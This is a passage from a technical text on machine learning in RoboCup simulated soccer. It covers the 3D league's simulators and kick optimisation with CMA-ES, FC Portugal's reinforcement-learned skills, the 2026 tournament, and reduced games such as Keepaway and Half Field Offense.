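Until 2025 the league played in SimSpark, a simulator from the early 2000s. The robot was a model of the NAO with 22 joints, and from 2012 each side had eleven of them on a field of 30 by 20 metres. As in the 2D league, a separate program controlled each player and could communicate with its teammates only through the server. *Designing a Skilled Soccer Team for RoboCup* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) reports that each program received readings from the joints and balance sensors every 0.02 seconds, with a one-step delay, and could send new joint commands at the same rate.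 It received visual information from a 120-degree cone every 0.04 seconds.

A ten-minute match has 30,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, five times as many as a 2D match has cycles. Because the steps are shorter, a discount factor of 0.99, which by the measure used earlier gives a horizon of ten seconds in the 2D league, gives only two seconds here, enough for a kick but not for an attack. A program learning a whole match from joint commands would also have to learn to stand before it could learn whether a pass was a good choice.

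Team actions are slower too. A 2D player at full speed could cover the length of its field in about 11 seconds, while a NAO walking at 0.9 metres per second needs 33 seconds to cover a much shorter one. Kicks also take time to prepare. Before 2017, players on the University of Texas at Austin's team, UT Austin Villa, had to stand stably on both feet before kicking. Their fastest kicks took about half a second and travelled a little over five metres, while kicks of up to 20 metres could take two seconds, in which time a walking opponent can come 1.8 metres closer. The kicker may also fall over and be out of play until it gets up.

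### UT Austin Villa and CMA-ES

UT Austin Villa won every 3D tournament from 2014 to 2021. Its kicks were sequences of poses, each setting the robot's joint angles at one moment. In one version, the team optimised the angle of every joint except those of the head at each of 12 successive simulation steps, or about 260 parameters for each kicking distance. A small change in one angle also affects the robot's balance and every later pose, so nobody can work out by hand what it will do to the ball.

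The team searched for good values with *CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. CMA-ES treats the simulator as a black box. It needs only a score for each complete set of parameters, such as how far the ball went, and does not have to work out which joint movement deserved the credit. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a number of candidates at random around a centre m, from a normal distribution with overall step size σ and shape C.
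2. Try each candidate in the simulator and score it.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates.
4. Stretch the distribution along the directions in which the best candidates lay, and adjust the step size.

Leaving out a term that follows the trend over several rounds, the shape changes according to

new C = (1 − c) × C + c × Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ

where yᵢ is the step from the old centre to the i-th of the best candidates, divided by σ, wᵢ is its weight, and c sets how fast the shape changes.

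Take a kick with only two parameters, the backswing of the leg and the bend of the knee, and a starting centre of (30°, 50°). Six candidates might give these results:

| Backswing | Knee bend | Distance of the kick |
|---|---|---|
| 25° | 55° | 6 m |
| 38° | 44° | 11 m |
| 33° | 58° | 8 m |
| 27° | 42° | 5 m |
| 41° | 53° | 12 m |
| 35° | 47° | 10 m |

If the best three candidates are weighted equally, the new centre is (38°, 48°). All three had a larger backswing than the old centre, but some had more knee bend and some had less. The next candidates will therefore vary more in backswing than in knee bend, and the search will move faster in the direction that has produced better results.

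The computation needed rises quickly with the number of parameters. C contains three distinct numbers for two parameters and 33,930 for 260. The search has to estimate these numbers from noisy trials, since the same settings can produce a good kick once and a fall the next time. If a search tests 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds and gives each candidate ten kicks, it needs 200,000 kicks. At five seconds each, they take about 12 days of simulated time, although many computers can share the work because the candidates in a round are independent.

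### Overlapping layered learning

A team needs many such skills, and they have to work together. A kick learned from a perfect standing position may fail when the robot arrives at the ball a few centimetres out of position, still swaying from its walk. In *UT Austin Villa 2014*, MacAlpine, Depinet and Stone (2015) distinguish two older versions of the layered learning described in the previous section. Sequential layered learning freezes a skill before the next one is learned on top of it, while concurrent layered learning lets the lower skill's parameters keep changing as the next skill is learned.

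Suppose a robot has learned a walk with 40 parameters and must now learn a kick with 60. Freezing the walk limits the search to the kick's 60 parameters, but the kick must then work from however the walk ends. Leaving the walk's parameters open lets it adapt to the kick, but the search then covers all 100 parameters and may damage a walk that already worked. *Overlapping layered learning* opens only the walk parameters that affect the transition between the two skills. If five parameters control how the robot slows down and places its feet beside the ball, the search covers those five and the kick's 60.

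The method has three forms:

- Two skills are learned separately, and a further search then adjusts only the parameters that join them.
- Part of the earlier skill stays open while the later one is learned, as in the example of the walk and the kick.
- After the later skill is finished, the search returns to the earlier one and refines it to suit.

MacAlpine and Stone (2018) describe the method as a compromise between freezing the lower layers and leaving all layers open to further learning. Their 2014 team, UT Austin Villa, learned 19 behaviours this way, some building on others and some in parallel. The team said that optimising getting up, walking and kicking was a key component of winning that year's title. As in the 2D league, the title alone does not show how much the learned skills contributed.

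UT Austin Villa's formation specified a set of target positions, and a hand-designed rule assigned players to them so that the longest distance any player had to walk was as short as possible. If several assignments tied, the rule compared the next-longest distance, and so on.

This differs from minimising the total distance, the aim in the earlier example of two defenders swapping places. Suppose player A stands at 0 metres on a line, player B stands at 3 metres, and the formation needs players at 3 and 6 metres. If both move up, each walks 3 metres. If B stays and A goes to the far position, A walks 6 metres. The total is 6 metres either way, but at 0.9 metres per second the players are in position after 3.3 seconds in the first case and 6.7 seconds in the second. In the second case, A would also have to walk through or around B. Avoiding collisions matters much more for humanoids than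 for discs, because both players can fall.

### FC Portugal's learned skills

FC Portugal, which had won the 2D title in 2000, won the 3D title in 2022 with skills learned through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network is the policy. The team trained the network with PPO, adding a term that rewarded it for treating the left and right sides of the body alike.

In 2021, FC Portugal's players could sprint at 3.69 metres per second, run along a curve at 3.44, and kick the ball without slowing down. They used this skill only at kick-offs, where it led to 38 per cent of the team's goals at that year's RoboCup. The team finished sixth. Abreu and colleagues concluded that it had good individual skills but lacked cohesion, and they wrote a new code base from scratch.

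The new skills share a designed rhythm. A simple formula makes the robot step on the spot, lifting each foot to a height of

h(t) = H × sin(π t / T)

with H = 2 centimetres and T = 0.16 seconds. The foot is 1.4 centimetres off the ground after 0.04 seconds, reaches its highest point at 0.08 and lands at 0.16. The network for walking or dribbling then adds corrections to the positions and angles of the ankles and to the shoulder joints, and a fixed calculation converts the result into angles for the leg joints. The robot starts out stepping and has to learn only where to go, so a network with a single hidden layer of 64 units is enough. Because walking and dribbling share the rhythm, a player can also switch between them without stopping.

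| Skill | Training steps | What earned a reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint and running kick (2021) | 340 million, in three stages | Speed in the right direction, then the ball's speed | Kicks of 9.1 m on average |
| Walk in any direction | 50 million | Getting closer to a moving target while facing the right way | 0.70–0.90 m/s |
| Short kick | 15 million | The ball stopping close to its target | Average error of 0.14 m at 3 m and 0.62 m at 9 m |
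| Long kick | 25 million | The same | 19.2 m on average |

The walking reward, for instance, was

r = progress towards the target × 1.03^(−error in degrees) + a small bonus for precision near the target

A robot that makes the same progress while facing 20 degrees away from the required direction receives about 55 per cent as much reward. The short kick lasted at most 0.2 seconds, or ten steps. Its reward came when the ball had stopped, so the learning algorithm had to assign credit among no more than ten commands by one robot.

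Learning the sprint and its kick still took 340 million steps. At 0.02 seconds per step, that is 79 days of simulated time for one robot with no opponents. Qin and colleagues' full 2D teams trained for about 35 days of simulated time, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of difficulty.

Reis (2025), in *FC Portugal*, calls it impossible to create competitive 3D skills by hand. Learning also made it easier to respond to a rule change. The team's first dribble kept the ball between the robot's feet at up to 1.41 metres per second, and opponents could hardly stop it without a foul. Reis recalls that two weeks before the 2023 tournament, the league settled on a rule that made it a foul for a player to keep the ball within 12 centimetres for more than five seconds while no opponent was within 75 centimetres. FC Portugal retrained the dribble, giving no reward whenever the ball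 was within 11.5 centimetres. The new version was about half as fast, at 0.71 metres per second, but it was legal, and the team won the title again.

### Which decisions stayed designed

Abreu and colleagues credit the 2022 title to the new skills "along with a hand-tuned strategy". A path-finding algorithm guided players around obstacles, and the goalkeeper had no special learned skills and mostly had to stand in the right place. In the version of the code that the team later released to other groups, the players follow a simple formation and kick the ball towards the opponents' goal.

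One skill, the *push*, came closer to learned teamwork. Players used it to move the ball in crowded situations, with opponents in the way. The skill's upper part chose a direction for the ball about three times a second, and its lower part moved the joints 50 times a second to push the ball that way. The upper part received the positions of surrounding players on a radar-like grid of 80 points, where five circles around the ball crossed 16 lines. Each point had one sensor for teammates and one for opponents.

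Simulating 22 humanoids would have made training very slow. Abreu and colleagues therefore simulated only the player nearest the ball on each team as a complete robot and represented the others as moving points. Training still took a week on one server processor. It also used the exact positions of the ball and all players. Players lack this information in matches, so the team tried to compensate by having them tell one another what they saw.

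The push was the only behaviour FC Portugal trained with several agents, and it controlled only where one player pushed the ball. The formation set the other players' positions. The team used the push in winning two regional competitions, in Brazil in 2022 and Portugal in 2023, but the ball-holding rule made it unusable and the developers had time to retrain only the dribble. FC Portugal therefore won the 2023 world title without the part of its system closest to learned team play.

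To see how much better movement helped, Abreu and colleagues used records of all major tournaments from 2008 to 2023 to compare each team's movement with its final rank. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They chose its sign so that positive values meant an association with better results.

| Measure | Average correlation with success |
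|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.81 |
| Distance covered per player | 0.81 |
| Maximum speed | 0.60 |
| Share of time spent on the ground | −0.49 |

A team gains less from one fast skill than from moving well throughout the match. FC Portugal had by far the highest top speed in 2019 and 2021 and came sixth both times. In 2021 its robots spent 11 per cent of open play on the ground, so on average more than one of the eleven was lying down. With new skills in 2022, that share fell to 3 per cent, and the average distance each player covered rose from 134 to 216 metres.

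UT Austin Villa had the opposite experience when it introduced running in 2023. Its players' time on the ground doubled from 3 to 6 per cent and the distance they covered fell by more than half, which Abreu and colleagues attribute to instability.

The correlations are strong and hold over many years, but groups that build good movement probably build good tactics too. FC Portugal changed its skills, its code and its strategy between 2021 and 2022, so its rise from sixth to first doesn't measure the value of learning alone. A better test would pair each strategy, old and new, with each set of skills, and play all four versions against the same opponents.

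### A new simulator and a new champion in 2026

In 2026 the league replaced SimSpark, along with the robot body that teams had built their skills for. Robohub's *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* (2025), an interview with Klaus Dorer and Stefan Glaser of Offenburg University, explains why. SimSpark's physics was less realistic so that the computers of its time could simulate 22 players at once. In particular, the ground was forgiving enough that a robot could step down hard without immediately falling. Glaser wrote the new MuJoCo simulator so that movements would transfer more easily to physical robots.

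RoboCup announced the change in its call for the 2026 tournament. The final rules allowed simulated versions of two humanoid robots, the T1 and the K1, in place of the NAO, and teams could mix the two. RoboCup also limited players' messages to ten bytes and had the referee move any outfield player that failed to get up within 30 seconds.

The new motors also need different commands. Benz, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *The magmaOffenburg 2026 RoboCup 3D Simulation Team*, list five numbers for each joint: a desired angle, a desired speed, a gain for each of these and an extra torque. In the usual form of such control, the motor's torque is

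torque = kp × (desired angle − angle) + kd × (desired speed − speed) + extra torque

Suppose kp = 100 and kd = 5, and a knee is 0.2 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second when it should be still. The motor applies 20 − 5 = 15 newton-metres. The robot sags if the gains are too low, and may shake and lose its balance if they are too high. A policy trained for the NAO's body and SimSpark's joint-speed commands is of little use here, and Benz and colleagues report that they had to create practically all behaviours for the T1 from scratch.

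FC Portugal arrived as reigning champion but lost three matches by a combined 25–0, a margin that luck is unlikely to explain. Apollo3D, a joint team of three Chinese universities, beat it 9–0, according to Offenburg University's *Team Magma wins all of its group matches in the seeding round* (2026). The next day Offenburg's own team, magmaOffenburg (Magma), beat it 10–0, according to the university's *Team Magma Celebrates Four Easy Wins* (2026). Magma won 6–0 when they met again.

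| Stage | Results among the leading teams |
|---|---|
| Seeding round | Magma 2–0 Dionysus |
| First group stage | Apollo3D 1–1 Dionysus |
| Second group stage | Dionysus 3–0 Magma |
| Third group stage | Apollo3D 3–0 Magma |
| Semi-final | Dionysus 2–0 Magma |
| Final | Apollo3D 6–2 Dionysus |

Dionysus, from Jiangnan University, was tied 2–2 with Apollo3D at half-time in the final. Offenburg University's *Magma Reaches the World Championship Podium Once Again* (2026) describes Dionysus's robots as the fastest in the tournament but says they fell very often. Apollo3D's robots were slightly slower but fell much less and kicked more precisely. This fits the earlier tournaments, where maximum speed predicted success less well than average speed.

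The results do not show which change caused FC Portugal's collapse. The new simulator is an obvious explanation, because a learned kick cannot be carried over to another body the way a formation can with new coordinates. But the tournament also had a larger field and seven players a side instead of eleven, and FC Portugal may have had less time to prepare.

They also don't show that the best learner won. Sun Wei (2026), in the *Yangcheng Evening News*, reports that Apollo3D linked vision more closely to whole-body movement, so that its robots stayed stable when their perception fluctuated, and connected low-level control to team strategy, but Sun names no learning method. The team had drawn two matches on its way to the final. The night before the final, its members went through video and log files frame by frame to revise the robots' positions, roles and attacking logic. The older *Apollo3D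 Team Description Paper* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) mentions a framework for optimising movement and a separate upper-level strategy, but that was for the SimSpark simulator.

The undated *Dionysus Team Description Paper*, by Zhang, Chen and Chen, also predates the change. It describes a team built on FC Portugal's released code, in which players defended designed zones and changed roles as the ball moved. The developers had not yet made reinforcement learning work for kicking, so they transferred kicks from another code base and adjusted the joint parameters by hand. One of these, an 11-metre kick, had an unwanted pause before the leg swung. The team that reached the 2026 final must have had different movements for its new robots, but the paper does not cover how it made them.

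Magma is the only leading team with a clear account of learning on the new robot. Its walk came from deep reinforcement learning in another simulator, for the university's physical T1 robots. Its two get-up movements, from the front and from the back, were trained in the new league simulator. Hand-written code controlled when to use them and the major choices in play, including where to move. Benz and colleagues describe the team as it was in October 2025, when it played three a side, so some of this may have changed by July. At that point, like FC Portugal, it used learned movement under a hand-designed team strategy.

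### Playing with strangers

In an ordinary match, players cooperate only with teammates that share their code and locker-room agreement. From 2013, RoboCup also tested how well they cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, through *drop-in player challenges* in its simulation leagues and in the Standard Platform League for physical robots. The organisers put programs from different groups on the same side, without letting the groups agree on tactics beforehand, and changed the combinations from game to game. In simulation, a group's score was the average goal difference of the sides its players appeared on.

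The average is useful because the teammates' strengths largely cancel out. Suppose ten groups each supply two players, and each game divides the groups into two sides of five. There are 126 possible divisions. If a side's expected goal difference is the total strength of its five groups minus that of the other five, then over all 126 games

average for group i = s(i) − (1/9) × the sum of the other groups' strengths

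where s(i) is what group i's players add. The factor of 1/9 arises because any other group is a teammate in 56 games and an opponent in 70. The averages then rank the groups by what they contribute, even though every goal belonged to a mixed side.

Chance remains a problem. If the goal difference in a single game has a standard deviation of two goals, an average over 126 games has a standard error of about 0.18, and a tournament has time for far fewer games. The score also mixes cooperation with physical skill, because a robot that kicks accurately and never falls will help any side, even if it ignores its teammates. Measuring cooperation would require comparing players with equal physical skills, or checking whether a group does better with unfamiliar teammates than its results in ordinary matches would predict.

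To cooperate well with strangers, a player has to behave differently than it would under a designed team strategy. UT Austin Villa's assignment rule prevents two players from heading for the same position only if both apply it. A stranger might follow another rule, or chase the ball all match. The player then has to watch what its teammates do and fill the gap they leave. A policy trained only with copies of itself could also struggle with strangers, since it may learn to pass to places where only its copies always run.

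## Reduced games cut from the RoboCup simulator

When a learning team loses a full match, it is hard to tell why because the match combines so many difficulties. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin therefore made smaller games from the 2D simulator and kept its physics. In Keepaway, a few players try to keep the ball. In Half Field Offense, a few attackers try to score at one end of the field. Learned players have matched or beaten hand-written ones in several versions of these games, but in most versions hand-written code still moved the players. Players whose learned policies sent the simulator's own commands either played alone or did not learn to pass.

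### Keepaway

In keepaway, three "keepers" try to keep the ball inside a 20-by-20-metre square while two "takers" try to win it. The episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the square. In *Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Keepaway*, Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann (2005) trained the keepers against takers that followed a fixed program and ran straight at the ball.

The keeper with the ball could hold it, pass to the nearer teammate or pass to the farther one. For everything else, including shielding the ball, making the several kicks needed for a pass and intercepting, the players used hand-written skills from CMUnited's 1999 team. Keepers without the ball followed a fixed rule and had nothing to learn. A keeper went to a loose ball if it could get there first, and otherwise moved into open space.

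Each decision depends on 13 numbers.

| State variables | How many |
|---|---|
| Distance of each player from the centre of the square | 5 |
| Distance from the keeper with the ball to each other player | 4 |
| Distance from each teammate to the nearest taker | 2 |
| For each teammate, the smallest angle between the line of the pass and the line to a taker | 2 |

The reward for a choice is the number of cycles until the keeper's next decision or the end of the episode. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the remaining time in possession. The value Q(s, a) therefore estimates how many more cycles the team will keep the ball if the keeper takes action a in situation s.

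No table could hold a value for every situation, so Stone and colleagues used *tile coding*, which divides each variable into intervals, or tiles, 3 metres wide for distances and 10 degrees wide for angles. The division is repeated 32 times, with the tiles shifted by 1/32 of their width each time. With 13 variables, each situation falls into 13 × 32 = 416 tiles, and Q is the sum of their weights. Two distances 1.5 metres apart share half their tiles, so half of what a keeper learns at one distance carries over to the other.

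The learning rule is called *Sarsa*, after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, next state s′, next action a′. It compares the old estimate with what happened and moves it an eighth of the way:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + 0.125 × δ

Suppose a keeper values a pass at 90 cycles and makes it. The ball comes back 40 cycles later, and the keeper decides to hold it, which it values at 70. Then δ = 40 + 70 − 90 = 20, and the value of the pass rises to 92.5. The increase of 2.5 is spread over 416 weights, so each rises by 0.006. If a taker had won the ball after 10 cycles, there would be no next action, so δ = 10 − 90 = −80 and the value would fall to 80.

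The full method, Sarsa(λ), also passes part of each error back to earlier choices, and λ sets how much. Stone and colleagues found that λ made little difference and mostly used 0. Each keeper learned only from its own experience and picked a random action 1 per cent of the time to keep exploring.

| Policy | Possession with complete, exact vision | Possession with limited, noisy vision |
|---|---|---|
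| Always hold | 4.8 s | 4.9 s |
| Random choice | 5.5 s | 6.1 s |
| Hand-coded | 5.6 s | 8.2 s, or 9.6 s after tuning |
| Learned | About 15 s | 9.6–11.1 s |

The learned keepers' large lead with exact vision is partly due to a weak hand-coded policy, which barely beat random choice. For realistic vision, Stone and colleagues wrote a better policy that passed to the most open teammate if that teammate was open enough. A student tuned its two parameters by trying about 30 combinations. The learned keepers did only slightly better than this policy, and they needed about 25 hours of simulated play, equal to 150 full matches.

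The better approach depended on the size of the square. In a 30-metre square, the tuned rule kept the ball for 19.8 seconds and the learned keepers for 18.2. In a 10-metre square, the learned keepers kept it for 3.7 seconds and the tuned rule for 2.7. With plenty of space, the obvious strategy of waiting for the takers and then passing to the free teammate works well. In small squares, the learned keepers held the ball until both takers had almost reached it, then passed towards two teammates standing close together. If one missed the ball, the other could often reach it.

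Limited vision reduced the learners' possession time by about a third, even though they did not have to learn where to look. A hand-written rule made a keeper hold the ball and search whenever it lacked reliable information about a teammate.

Learning took about 15 hours with three keepers against two takers, 30 with four against three and 70 with five against four. If the time kept doubling with each player added per side, eleven against ten would take about 4,500 hours, or 160 million cycles. That is a long extrapolation from three points, but it is only about five times the practice that Qin and colleagues gave their full-match teams. The number of players alone may therefore not explain why a full match is so hard to learn.

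In the other experiment, a single keeper learned much faster alongside two trained teammates than when all three learned together. Two learners with one trained teammate learned as slowly as three learners. The final policies were about equally good.

In *Learning RoboCup-Keepaway with Kernels*, Jung and Polani later replaced tile coding with a more flexible way of estimating values. Their preliminary results were clearly better than the best from tile coding, so the 2005 figures are not the best possible for the game.

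### Half Field Offense

*Half Field Offense in RoboCup Soccer* (Kalyanakrishnan, Liu and Stone, 2007) describes a game on half of the field in which four attackers must both keep the ball and score against four defenders and a goalkeeper. Each attack starts near the halfway line and ends when the attackers score, the ball goes out of play or a defender wins the ball.

The attacker with the ball chooses among three passes, a dribble towards the goal and a shot, based on 17 distances and angles. As in Keepaway, hand-written skills carry out the chosen action, and the other attackers follow fixed rules, holding an arc-shaped formation unless they need to fetch the ball. The reward is 1 for a goal, −0.2 for losing the ball to a defender, and −0.1 for putting it out of play or into the goalkeeper's hands. There is no separate reward for a successful pass.

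Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues first tried the Keepaway method, in which a player updates an action's value only when it next has the ball or when the attack ends. They found two weaknesses. Suppose attacker A passes to B, who dribbles three times and passes to C, who returns the ball to B for a shot. A does not get the ball back, so its pass earns 1 if B scores and −0.1 if the goalkeeper catches the shot, although the pass was equally good in both cases. This delay does less harm in Keepaway, because the reward there is elapsed time and one late mistake changes it little. The second weakness is that another attacker, D, learns nothing from the attack because it never touches the ball.

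The other weakness is that D learns nothing from the attack, and neither A nor C learns that B's shot was a good choice. This matters most at the start of training, when goals are rare, since players choosing at random scored in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks.

The solution was to share experience. After each action, the player who took it broadcasts the situation, the action and the reward, and every attacker makes the same Sarsa update. In the example, the Keepaway method produces seven updates across the whole team, while sharing gives each of the four players all seven. Sharing also lets the players evaluate A's pass as soon as B receives the ball, using the current estimate of the value of B's next action. If attacks from B's position end in a goal 30 per cent of the time and a catch otherwise, that estimate should settle near 0.23, whereas the final result of each attack is either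 1 or −0.1.

The messages went through the simulator's trainer program, and the players needed them only for learning. Because all four players started with the same values and made almost the same updates, the method came close to parameter sharing.

After 30,000 attacks, players that shared experience scored 32 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for players that learned separately. Both figures are averages over at least 30 training runs, so the difference is well established. Sharing also sped up learning in Keepaway but did not noticeably improve the final policy. This suggests that sharing helps most when success is rare and comes late.

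The scoring rate also depended heavily on the defence. When Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues trained the attackers against defenders from UvA Trilearn, the 2003 champion, the attackers scored 11 per cent of the time with sharing and 5 per cent without it. UvA Trilearn's own attackers did slightly better than 11 per cent, though the gap could be due to chance. Against the original defence, UvA Trilearn's attackers had scored at most half as often as the learned team, but nobody had tuned them for this game. All players had noisy vision in every direction, and there was no offside rule.

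### One attacker and the simulator's own commands

In both games so far, agents learned to choose among hand-coded skills. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, removed those skills but also the teammates and opponents. One attacker started at a random place in the attacking half, away from the ball, and had up to 500 cycles to score in an empty goal.

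In each cycle the attacker chose to dash, turn, tackle or kick, and set that command's power or direction. An action that combines a choice from a list with continuous values for that choice is called a *parameterised action*. Hausknecht and Stone used two neural networks. The "actor" output a score for each of the four commands and values for all six of their parameters, and the attacker carried out the command with the highest score. The "critic" estimated how much reward would follow. Training adjusted the actor's outputs in the direction that raised the critic's estimate.

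The critic kept pushing the parameters beyond their limits, for instance towards a dash power of 120 when the maximum is 100. Hausknecht and Stone solved this by multiplying each upward push by

(maximum − current value) / (maximum − minimum)

At a power of 90, the upward push is multiplied by 0.1. At 120, the factor is −0.2, so the push reverses and lowers the power. All seven attackers trained this way learned to score, while none of the four trained with two simpler methods did.

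The networks' input was more processed than their output. They received 58 numbers from the world model in HELIOS's base code, so the attacker did not have to work out its own position.

It also needed a carefully designed reward:

r = decrease in distance to the ball + 1 on first reaching the ball + 3 × decrease in the ball's distance to the goal + 5 for a goal

A kick that moves the ball a distance x straight towards the goal also moves it about x away from the player, so the two terms would cancel if they had equal weights. The factor of 3 gives the kick a net reward of about 2x. *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht, 2016) reports that the attacker never learned to approach the ball when goals were the only reward.

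Training took 3 million cycles, or about 20,000 episodes, and three days on one graphics processor. The attackers learned to approach the ball after about 1,500 episodes and began scoring at around 10,000. In tests of 100 episodes each, the seven trained attackers scored 80, 84, 94, 96, 98, 99 and 100 times. A hand-written HELIOS attacker scored 96 per cent of the time and took 72 cycles on average to score, compared with 105 to 119 for the trained attackers.

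Hausknecht and Stone say that their best learners scored more reliably than the hand-written attacker, which they describe as the 2012 world champion. But the code they cite is agent2d, later renamed HELIOS-base, so they probably compared their learners with the base code rather than the competition team.

The difference in reliability is also small. In a longer test reported in *Half Field Offense* (Hausknecht, Mupparaju and colleagues, 2016), the hand-written attacker scored in 96.2 per cent of 1,000 episodes. A learner with that scoring rate would have about a 2 per cent chance of scoring in all of 100 episodes, and the chance that at least one of seven such learners would do so is about 14 per cent. It is safer to conclude that a single network learned to find, move and shoot the ball about as reliably as competent hand-written code, but more slowly.

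The same software paper shows how much the choice of actions matters. An attacker that sent random basic commands never scored or approached the ball. One that chose randomly among agent2d's ready-made actions scored in an empty goal 41 per cent of the time. A Sarsa learner using those actions scored 91.1 per cent of the time without a shaped reward. It received only +1 for a goal and −1 for a failed attack.

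### Adding a goalkeeper and teammates

The first deep-learning method failed to score reliably once agent2d's goalkeeper stood in the goal. Hausknecht and Stone (2016), in *On-Policy vs. Off-Policy Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the target towards which the critic adjusted its estimates:

target = β × the reward that actually followed + (1 − β) × (next reward + estimated value of the next state)

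The estimate in the second term is nearly always wrong at the start of training. The actual return is correct but noisy, and it includes the effects of random exploratory moves. With β = 0.2, an actual return of 5 and a second term of 2 give a target of 2.6. Of five values of β from 0 to 1, only 0.2 and 0.5 led to reliable scoring.

With β = 0.2, the attacker scored in all 100 test episodes. It started with the ball, three fifths of the way down the field. Hausknecht and Stone give agent2d's success rate as 81.4 per cent, but in the software paper that is the figure for two attackers, and the figure for one is 73.8 per cent. The learner did much better than either figure, but it trained and played against one fixed goalkeeper and may have found a weakness specific to that goalkeeper.

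Hausknecht and colleagues released their environment as open source, with benchmarks for games of different sizes. All the attackers in the table except agent2d's choose among ready-made actions, and the last four games include a goalkeeper.

| Attackers against defenders | Random | Hand-coded | Learned with Sarsa | agent2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 41.0% | 95.6% | 91.1% | 96.2% |
| 1 against 1 | 1.8% | 64.7% | 88.9% | 73.8% |
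| 2 against 1 | 0.7% | 65.7% | 92.3% | 81.4% |
| 2 against 2 | 0% | 46.7% | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 against 3 | 0% | 25.7% | 33.1% | 38.8% |

In attack, the learners beat agent2d by 15 percentage points with one attacker against one goalkeeper, but fell behind it at three against three. They did worse in defence. A learned goalkeeper facing one attacker conceded in 94.7 per cent of attacks, hardly better than a random goalkeeper's 96.7 per cent, while agent2d's conceded in 73.8 per cent. At three against three, learned defenders conceded in 69.2 per cent of attacks and agent2d's in 38.8 per cent.

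These teams still had agent2d's passing routine. Hausknecht tested whether two attackers could discover passing using the basic commands. In one experiment, a single controller received both players' observations and set their actions. It learned to use only one player, since one is enough to score in an empty goal. When the players had separate policies that shared some network layers or a memory of experience, both took part. Against a goalkeeper, such pairs scored fairly often, but they never learned to pass or cross and relied on individual attacks.

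Hausknecht had expected crosses to make scoring more reliable. The pair didn't cross the ball, perhaps because they did well enough without crosses and a first clumsy pass is more likely to lose the ball than a practised dribble. As with the pass into space described earlier, neither player gains by changing alone.

Hausknecht also tried to make communication necessary by pairing a "blind" player, which could hear but not see, with a teammate that could see but not move. The teammate had to guide the blind player to the ball. When each player's learning could directly alter the other's messages, the blind player's learning changed its teammate's messages to report the ball straight ahead, the position that would have suited the blind player best, instead of where the ball was. Results were better with a method that trained the messages to contain whatever information in the sighted player's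 view helped predict the blind player's reward.

Much of the later work on parameterised actions kept the easier, single-attacker game. *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning* (2018) used the same empty goal and shaped reward, and *Multi-Pass Q-Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Parameterised Action Spaces* (2019) also left out the goalkeeper.

Other studies added players but gave them higher-level actions. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Discrete-Continuous Hybrid Action Spaces* (2019) trained two attackers against a goalkeeper and two defenders against one attacker. Its players chose where to kick, run or dribble, and existing code worked out the commands. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement* (2019) reported coordinated play in a related free-kick game with two players a side. It compared using a separate learner for each attacker with using a single learner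 to choose both attackers' actions. The single learner is slower but may find better policies.

*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) used Half Field Offense to study play with unfamiliar teammates, again relying almost entirely on ready-made actions. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pitted three learning attackers against a HELIOS defender and goalkeeper to test whether learners can benefit from one another's experience. The 2026 environment by Qin and colleagues includes small scenarios in front of goal as well as full matches.

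### The parts of a match that disappear

Each game isolates a different difficulty. In keepaway it is choosing when and where to pass, in four against five it is assigning credit for a rare goal, and in the empty-goal game it is turning raw commands into useful movement. To isolate that difficulty, each game leaves out parts of soccer that affect which policy is best.

An attack in Half Field Offense ends when the defence wins the ball, so the attackers never have to defend. Suppose sending an extra player forward raises the chance of scoring from 10 to 12 per cent, but also raises the chance of conceding on the counter-attack from 3 to 6 per cent. In a match, this would lower the team's expected goal difference by 0.01 per attack. Half Field Offense has no counter-attacks, so a learner would send the player forward every time.

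The reduced games also leave out positioning far from the ball. In Keepaway and the four-against-five game, the learned policy acts only while its player has the ball. In a full match, such a policy would control each player less than 5 per cent of the time if all 22 had the ball equally often. Even in the games where attackers learn to move without the ball, every player is close to the same attack, so no one has to guard the far side of the field in case play comes back a minute later.

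Reduced games are also shorter than full matches. The deep-learning attackers took 10 to 12 seconds to score against an empty net, and possession in Keepaway lasted about as long. Such short episodes hardly test stamina, so a learner that starts each one with full stamina can run at full speed with little penalty. These games also have no running score or match clock, so an attacker never has a reason to choose a safe pass to protect a lead.

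Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expected that a policy learned in Half Field Offense could fit naturally into a full team, because the task is a realistic part of a match. Keepaway provides some support for this. According to Stone and colleagues, the team that came third at RoboCup in 2000 successfully used an eleven-a-side version of Keepaway, but that version was written by hand.

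## End-to-end learning in small-sided games

Hausknecht's pairs of attackers, trained using the RoboCup simulator's basic commands, never learned to pass. Agents in other simulators have learned to pass in games of two or three a side, where both teams learn by playing each other. These agents control their own movement instead of choosing from ready-made passes and runs. But they receive almost exact positions for every player, follow simpler rules than RoboCup's, and have only one or two teammates to coordinate with.

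### Two against two with simple bodies

Liu, Lever and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained two-a-side teams in MuJoCo, the physics engine that the 3D league adopted in 2026 (*Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, 2019). Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. Its three controls accelerate it, turn it and make it jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. It sets these controls every 0.05 seconds. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds, so each player makes at most 900 decisions.

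A player receives 93 numbers describing its own movement and the positions and velocities of the ball, its teammate and both opponents. Players can move through one another, so there are no fouls. When the ball leaves the pitch, the simulator returns it to a nearby spot.

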